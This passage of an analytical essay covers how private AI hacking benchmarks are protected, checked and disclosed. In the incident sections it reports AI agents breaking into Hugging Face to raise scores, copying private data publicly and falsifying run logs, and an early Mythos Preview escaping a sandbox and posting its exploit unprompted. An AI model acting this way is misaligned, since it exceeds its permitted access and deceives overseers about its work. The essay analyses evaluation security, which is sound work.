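These rules keep out crawlers and casual downloaders, and OpenCyberRange knows which accounts have access. The page shows five downloads in the previous month, few enough to investigate individually after a leak. The number may be low because the review is strict or because few people have asked for access.

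The email requirement is weaker than it looks. Anyone can register a web domain for a few dollars and create an organisational address, and criminals can use stolen university accounts. The human reviewer has to catch these cases. After approval, OpenCyberRange depends mostly on the user's promise. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a gate doesn't prevent someone from reposting the data on a less protected site.

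The ban on training also rules out useful research, such as measuring how much training on the test improves a model's ability to attack. An exception for approved experiments would allow this research but require more reviewing.

### Grading on the evaluator's server

An evaluator can also publish the tasks but keep the answers and the grader on its own server. Others submit their models' work and get a score. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a developer can still collect the public tasks, have its staff solve them and train on the results, perhaps without knowing they came from a test. They add that the host has to keep the server running for years, and that people may not bother to use it. For five datasets with such servers, they found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose developers had cited the dataset but reported results on its public practice portion instead of using the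 server.

When the answer to a hacking task is an exploit, every successful run leaves a new copy of the exploit in the run log, which belongs to whoever ran the agent. Hiding the reference solution then protects only the tasks that no model has solved yet.

The evaluator could host the vulnerable targets too, so that nobody can download them. But the agent would then need a connection from its closed environment to the evaluator's server, and it might escape through that connection. The evaluator could also run the agents itself, but paying for them is expensive for a test as large as ExploitGym.

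If the server grades unlimited submissions, developers can also use the grades for reinforcement learning. Evaluators can prevent most of this by limiting submissions, though a low limit makes it harder for honest researchers to repeat their runs.

### Hiding the tasks from the company under test

Even a fully private test has to be shown to the model, so if the model runs on its developer's computers, the evaluator sends the developer the tasks every time. Jacovi and colleagues therefore count a task as compromised after its first use unless the developer guarantees not to train on it, and they advise evaluators to refuse to test models without that guarantee. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an estimate that people testing closed models through web interfaces had exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets.

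Companies can promise not to keep the test data, but evaluators usually can't check. Companies could instead give evaluators a copy of the model, but they rarely do because the copy could be stolen. *TRUCE* (2024) describes two ways to avoid both problems. The two sides can give the model and the test data to a third party they both trust, or they can send them in encrypted form to secure hardware that neither side can look into.

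Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report the first use of such hardware with one organisation's private test and another's proprietary model of this class. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages that nobody else can forge.
2. One side starts an enclave, a sealed part of the computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a new key, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it.
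3. The chip signs a hash of the software in the enclave. Each side checks that the hash matches the software it has agreed to.
4. The company sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its tasks, both through encrypted connections.
5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends out the results and shuts down.

Both sides may also want to hide some of their code, but hidden code could send out the other side's data. Trask and colleagues would let each side hide parts of its code if software can confirm that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send anything over a network.

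In the pilot, AVERI, a research institute that works on checking AI systems, ran private prompts from the safety test AILuminate on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. No model had processed these prompts before. The encryption slows computation by less than 5%. Most of the work went into legal agreements and code review.

An evaluator normally has to trust that the chip maker and the cloud company won't work together against it. AVERI had to trust Google much more, because Google owned the model, the machine ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on the software. The team also couldn't rewrite Gemini's code to use only approved operations, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. The pilot therefore shows that the procedure can work, but not that it would have stopped Google from reading the prompts. Most of the paper's authors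 work at Google or at OpenMined, which makes the software.

Hacking tests would be harder to run this way. The pilot used a small model on one graphics processor, and Trask and colleagues say that the largest models will need clusters of secure machines. A hacking agent also needs tools, hours of running time and a target to attack, all inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make such tests safer, because the hash would no longer match if a model altered its surroundings. But the chip calculates the hash as the software loads, so this might not catch later changes.

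### What secrecy can't keep out

Scores on a test can be too high even if the test never leaks. Angulo and colleagues identify five routes by which answers can reach a model, and keeping the tasks private closes only one of them, the copying of tasks into training data.

The second route is through the material behind the task. A private task built from an N-day has a public bug report and usually a public fix, and the model may have read both. In the third, a test asks the model to find a flaw in an old version of a program, and the model may remember the flaw if it was announced before the model's training data ended. In the fourth, the task is new but closely resembles thousands of published puzzles. In the fifth, the agent gets the answer during the test, for instance from a file left in the environment.

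Private tests of zero-days, like the one by Heldt and colleagues, avoid the second and third routes. Keeping other hacking tests private may protect them much less than their builders think. Angulo and colleagues had two people check whether 38 system cards, research papers and outside evaluations described controls against the five routes. None covered all five, and only 5% fully described a control for even the first. The two readers often disagreed, so the percentages are rough.

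### Stored answers as targets

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) at first reported that the models had obtained test solutions there. Heldt and colleagues add that agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

Whether the models obtained ExploitGym's solutions is now in dispute. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that investigated the incident, concluded that the agents could already produce valid flags and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face has also softened its account. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company now describes five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a link to test solutions, and doesn't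 say that every file was a real answer key.

In either version, agents attacked another company's systems because they expected to find something there that would raise their score. Evaluators should therefore treat both stored answers and the grader as targets. Approval rules apply to people who ask for a copy, so they don't stop an intruder who is already inside the host's systems. It is safest to have no stored answers, as with the many ExploitGym tasks that have no reference exploit, and next safest to keep them on a machine that no agent can reach.

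Human criminals also target evaluators. METR (2026) describes two incidents at METR itself. In March, someone stole a key to public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to the most advanced AI models, probed METR's public systems. During the same period, a bug in one of those systems could have let outsiders read unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive material that METR had put there by mistake. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug.

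### How anyone would notice a leak

METR learned of that bug because an independent security researcher found and reported it. METR missed the March theft for weeks, partly because it was used to running large tests, so heavy use and strange errors didn't stand out. OpenAI was also slow. Forlini reports that the company didn't know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week afterwards, although Angulo and colleagues note that it had first seen agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May. Hugging Face cut off the intruders and announced the incident before OpenAI realised that it was responsible.

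The agents' own run logs are not enough to detect such a break-in. METR and Redwood Research examined agents' logs and estimated that the agents had deliberately falsified parts of more than 7% of them. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to monitor network traffic from outside the test environment, where the agent can't alter the records.

They also suggest planting canaries in the answer key. For example, an evaluator could store a file of false flags for real tasks and keep the true ones elsewhere. An agent that submits a false flag has almost certainly read the file. False flags wouldn't catch an agent that read a stored exploit, carried out the attack and submitted the true flag. Evaluators could also plant impossible tasks. But OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst on tasks that might be impossible, so planting them could provoke the cheating they were meant to detect.

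Checking run logs can still reveal simpler leaks, though a first check may miss some. Anthropic had complete logs of Claude Sonnet 4.6's run on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, but its first check missed nine of the answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. After a better check found them, Anthropic corrected the score, which fell only from 74.72% to 74.01%.

Leaks into training data are harder to detect, since outsiders can rarely see what a company trained on. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) offers a statistical method. A model that has never seen a test should assign the published order of the questions no higher probability than a random order, but a model that memorised the file will tend to assign the published order a higher probability. The method worked on tests of 1,000 questions, which the paper calls small,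 but it would be much less sensitive on a private set of 40 tasks. It also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to the text, which companies often don't reveal.

Weinberg (2026), in *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data*, proposes hiding marks in text and code so that the owner can later show that a model was trained on that material. The builder of a gated test could put a different mark in each approved user's copy, which might reveal who leaked it. The marks might not survive if somebody rewrote the files.

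These methods can all prove that a test has leaked, but not that it hasn't. An evaluator who keeps both a public and a private set, as AISI does for escape tests, can also compare a model's scores on the two. A much higher score on the public set suggests that the model was exposed to the public answers. If both sets have leaked, there may be no gap.

### What closed tests cost

Private tests tend to be small, because only a few people can work on them and every task takes hours to build. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

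1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At a score of 50%, the margin of error is about 15 points either way with 40 tasks, and about 3 points with ExploitGym's 898. So a model that scores 50% on the small test might solve from 35% to 65% of similar tasks. If two models' results are independent, the margin for the difference between them is about 1.4 times as large, or 22 points with 40 tasks. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces this margin, as does repeating the runs, but neither makes 40 tasks more representative of real software.

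Heldt and colleagues calculated margins of error for the 209 public flaws in their study but presented the results from their five private environments as descriptive only. They estimated that GPT-5.5 repaired 11 percentage points fewer of the public flaws than it exploited, but even with 209 flaws, the 95% interval runs from 5 to 18 points.

Leaks are also harder to notice in a small test. If five of 40 answers leak to a model that would otherwise score 50%, its score rises by about six points on average. That is well within the margin of error, so nobody could detect the leak from the score alone.

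An evaluator would need about 385 tasks to get the margin down to five points. Each *CVE-Bench* task took five to 24 hours to verify, so verifying 385 at that rate would take one person roughly one to five years of full-time work. If the tasks leak, much of that work has to be redone, and an evaluator who can't tell which tasks leaked has to replace them all. Jacovi and colleagues call the constant creation of new test data "an expensive cat-and-mouse game".

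An evaluator can limit the damage from a leak by dividing a private test into batches and using a new one for each generation of models. With 200 tasks in five batches, a leak during testing would spoil only 40 of them, as long as the evaluator stores the batches separately. But the margin of error on each score would be 15 points instead of seven. AILuminate keeps a reserve of unused prompts for much the same reason, though writing a prompt is far easier than building a working vulnerable system.

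Requiring an institutional email address for access is hardest on independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Some of these people are very good at finding faults, as METR's experience shows, and when fewer people can read a test, its broken graders and exposed flags are likely to go unfixed for longer. Evaluators could accept other evidence of good faith, such as a record of responsibly reported vulnerabilities or a recommendation from an approved user. Reviewing applications would then take longer, but an applicant's record of reporting flaws probably predicts what they will do with the files better than their email address does.

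## Who can check closed results, and who decides on release

Even if a private hacking test never leaks, readers have to trust whoever holds it, often the company that made the model being tested. The company may want a low score because it makes the model easier to release, or a high score because it helps sell the model to security teams. Outsiders can still check a few things without seeing the tasks.

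### Hash commitments

A hash commitment lets people prove later that they had a file on a certain date and haven't changed it since. They publish the file's hash, the short code that Anthropic uses for its bug reports. A common formula, SHA-256, turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string or to make a second file with the same string.

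For a private hacking test, it could work like this:

1. Before testing any model, the evaluator puts the tasks, the grader and the scoring rules into one file.
2. The evaluator adds a long random number to the file.
3. The evaluator calculates the hash and publishes it with the date.
4. The evaluator tests the models and reports their scores.
5. When it is safe, the evaluator publishes the file, including the random number. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and compare.

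The random number matters most when the secret is short. If a company committed only to a score between 0 and 898, a reader could instantly hash all 899 possibilities and find the match. Adding a 128-bit random number creates far too many possibilities to try.

The hash stops an evaluator from secretly dropping awkward tasks or loosening the grader after seeing the results. It doesn't show that the tasks were good. An evaluator could also commit to five versions of a test and later reveal only the most flattering one, so readers need to know how many versions the evaluator hashed and when it will reveal them.

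When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used hashes for software flaws rather than test tasks. It described a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed, but for many others it published only hashes and promised to "reveal the specifics after a fix is in place". More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed on the day of the announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

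Once Anthropic publishes the finding behind one of these hashes, readers can confirm that the company had it in April. They still can't tell how often the model raised false alarms, which is what Schneier and Lie wanted to know. A company has little reason to publish the hash of a finding that turned out to be wrong. A hash of everything the model reported, taken before anyone sorted the reports, would be much more informative.

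With a single hash, the evaluator has to release the whole test file at once for others to check it, which is a problem when tasks become safe to publish at different times. A hash tree lets the evaluator release tasks separately. The evaluator hashes each task with its own random number, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left to publish. To show later that a task belonged to the original set, the evaluator releases it along with the neighbouring hashes on the way up the tree, while the other tasks stay secret. For a test of 898 tasks, each released task needs at most ten of these hashes.

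Commitments also make spot checks more useful. Suppose that a trusted reviewer picks 30 tasks at random after the evaluator has published the hash, and that one grader in ten is faulty. The chance that the sample includes at least one faulty grader is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

The evaluator can't repair the graders before the reviewer arrives, since the repaired files would no longer match.

### Reporting standards

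Even when the tasks are sound, a score can mislead readers who don't know how the evaluator ran the test. In biology, publishing a test question may itself be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) wrote a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of reporting they consider exemplary. The criteria cover, among other things, why a test is relevant to a real threat, how its builders graded it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how people score on the same questions.

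McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard because companies' reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge how good a test was. Companies can use it as a checklist, and readers can use it to grade them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it to grade three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard. The paper notes that several companies already gave many details to national AI safety institutes, but argues that public reporting lets a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

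STREAM's first version doesn't cover hacking, but much of the information it requires would be safe to publish for hacking tests too. An evaluator can state the time limit, the number of attempts, whether the agent had internet access and how many run logs a person read without revealing a task. Such details might have explained why GPT-5.5's score on ExploitGym nearly doubled in a month. ExploitGym's tasks are public, and access to them doesn't replace a good report of how the test was run.

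In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, proposes dividing information from biology tests into what companies should tell the public, what they should share only within trusted expert networks and what they should keep to themselves. Hacking tests could use the same tiers. The public would get the scores and test conditions, approved researchers would get the run logs, and nobody outside the company would get an exploit for an unfixed flaw. Hacking material could also move to more public tiers as people install fixes, whereas instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous.

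The tiers reflect the thinking of the Forum's member companies, which also have an interest in keeping information private. A company could easily put embarrassing evidence in the private tier and call it hazardous. Readers who see only the public tier can't tell whether this has happened, so someone outside the company has to look at the rest.

### Outside evaluators

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving staff at METR, the safety organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, almost the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all the information behind its safety decisions, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says they shouldn't own shares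 in the company or depend on it financially.

Six METR employees work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The first report under the arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered how much AI speeds up the company's own research rather than hacking. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already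 public, a much broader power than "certain sensitive findings" suggests.

METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether any conclusion depended heavily on the missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is far better than redacting without telling readers. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were quite unsure what to make of it. A second opinion would be most useful on evidence of that kind, but nobody outside can give one.

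In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay makes sense when a report describes a flaw that has no fix, for the same reasons that disclosure deadlines do. It could also push bad news past a product launch, so the agreements should set a maximum delay.

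OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, including tests of GPT-5's offensive hacking. The longer-term weakness of all these arrangements is that evaluators need the companies' permission to test again, so even an organisation that takes no money from a company may soften a report to keep its access.

For a private hacking test, an outside evaluator could read the tasks, rerun a sample and say whether the graders work. Redactions should weaken the evaluator's report less than they weakened METR's, because an evaluator can report how far the attacks got without explaining how they work. An outside evaluator could also have established who ran the ExploitBench tests of Mythos Preview.

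Secrecy agreements can also stop people from warning one another. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations Mythos Preview, had a non-disclosure agreement that kept partners from sharing what they found. In a letter included in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, US congressman Josh Gottheimer urged Anthropic to cancel that restriction and let partners tell other trusted companies, arguing that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

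### The unilateralist's curse

The people who build a hacking test usually decide for themselves whether to publish it. If several groups hold similar material, a single release makes the others' restraint nearly pointless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, most of a research team wants to keep a dangerous discovery secret, but one member mentions it at a conference and soon everybody knows.

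Suppose that ten groups have each found the same way out of a common type of container, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group judges this independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

No group has to be reckless for this to happen. The table shows how the risk grows with the number of groups.

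| Groups | If each errs 10% of the time | If each errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% |

The group that publishes will tend to be the one that most underestimated the danger, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The groups can share their evidence before anyone acts. A group that can't consult the others can ask what it would mean if it were the only one in favour of publishing, and become more cautious. Or all the groups can defer to a vote or an authority. If the ten groups in the example published only when at least six agreed, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%.

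Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem. If the release is beneficial and each of ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, requiring all ten to agree would block it 65% of the time.

The example assumes that the groups' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for hacking tests. Cybench, BountyBench and HackWorld all gave much the same justification for release, and the Cybench and BountyBench teams overlapped. If ten groups follow the same reasoning, they will mostly be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one makes the mistake stays close to 10%. Voting wouldn't help much either, so someone who reasons differently would have to examine the argument.

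The curse also matters less for a set of old N-days than for a general technique or an unfixed flaw, because a mistaken release of old N-days does limited harm. For example, a single outsider was enough to defeat the distributors' agreement to keep quiet about the unfixed Linux flaw of May 2026.

An AI under test can also publish attack details itself. Digital Watch reports that when Anthropic's researchers told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from an isolated computer, it succeeded and then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Rules about when researchers may publish do little to prevent this if the agent still has internet access.

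### Conference rules

Academic conferences push researchers towards openness, partly because so many published results have proved impossible to reproduce. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, tightened its rules for 2025 and expects authors to share their code, data and other research materials by default. Each paper needs a section on ethics and a section on open science that lists these materials, and authors have to justify withholding any of them.

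For its 2025 datasets and benchmarks track, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required authors to make their datasets and code available at submission. People should be able to get the data without a personal request to the authors, which is hard to reconcile with a test like PostExploitBench, where a person reviews each application for access. NeurIPS also has ethics reviewers, but the track's ordinary reviewers mainly judge whether a benchmark is useful and well documented.

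These rules suit most research, and a team with good reasons for secrecy can ask for an exception at USENIX Security. But the rules also affect careers, because researchers who hold back exploits instead of following the default of full release have to persuade reviewers that their results are still credible. This pressure to release is small, but nearly everyone in the field is under it, so their mistakes are less independent.

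Conferences could reduce the pressure to release tasks and still have the results checked. A reviewer could inspect the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and the paper could include a hash of them and a date for reconsidering their release. USENIX already has volunteers who examine authors' research materials, so this would be a modest extension of their work, although it would be harder to find reviewers who can safely handle working exploits.

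### The cryptography dispute

In December 2026 an argument began over whether governments should be able to stop this kind of work altogether. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had been testing how well unreleased models could break cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Both companies found weaknesses in systems that protect the internet and told the US government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and advises on how to make them, then asked AI companies to pause.

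On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The next day, The New York Times reported the request for a pause. VandeHei (2026) adds in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google, to a lesser extent, had also told the government about unexpectedly fast progress. According to VandeHei, the companies hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

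The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, so that people have time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument is standard among cryptographers.

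Anthropic and OpenAI replied on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also defended the testing, saying it shows what a model can do before release and gives defenders time. They cited Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries.

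The statement doesn't mention a pause, but The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story of 7 December, cites unnamed sources who said all three companies had paused their research, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had. If Reuters is right, the companies were quoting an argument against slowing research while their own was paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided more openly with the government, saying it should decide who sees such work and when.

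Goldwasser's distinction between research and disclosure is convincing for most hacking tests, because an evaluator can run a test and keep the results private. It is weaker than she suggests when the test is whether a model can break a widely used code. Once a company has found a way to do that, a thief needs to steal only one document, and there is no quick fix to install. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems, even after bringing the date forward by years. A pause delays the writing of such a document, but it also leaves the companies knowing less about what their models can do, and it doesn't bind researchers elsewhere.

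Anthropic had meanwhile published other cryptographic results in full. On 30 November it released AI-assisted findings about lattices, the mathematics behind one main family of post-quantum methods. Goldwasser writes that the proposed attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size to threaten any system in use. Anthropic seems right to have published these findings and withheld the ones somebody might use, but the public can check that judgment only for the lattice papers.

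The warning worked without any published evidence. According to Reuters, Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger cryptography, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply. People believed the warning because the NSA and two competing companies said much the same thing, and the companies had found the weaknesses separately. A single company announcing an alarming score on its own private test can't expect the same trust. The companies could still have published hashes of their findings so that experts could check their account in a few years, but the statement doesn't mention any.

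Reuters reports that the NSA is considering going further. Under the proposals, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in codes, and the agency would see important findings first. It isn't clear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The proposals would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and failed.

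A central authority is a standard answer to the unilateralist's curse, and the NSA is a plausible candidate. It hears from several companies at once, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills to test the best models. But the NSA also eavesdrops, so it can benefit when weaknesses go unfixed, and it can lose secrets too. The exploit behind WannaCry is widely believed to have been stolen from it. In this case the agency did push everyone towards safer codes, which is some evidence that it put defence first.

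Its decisions are also harder to check than a company's. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of the effort, and it may well have prevented harm, but outsiders cannot tell whether those models were dangerous. An independent panel with clearances could review such decisions and publish how many there were, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions. If the NSA's rules covered tests of AI code-breaking, most university researchers and nearly everyone outside the United States could not run them, including many who maintain the encryption software the tests are about.
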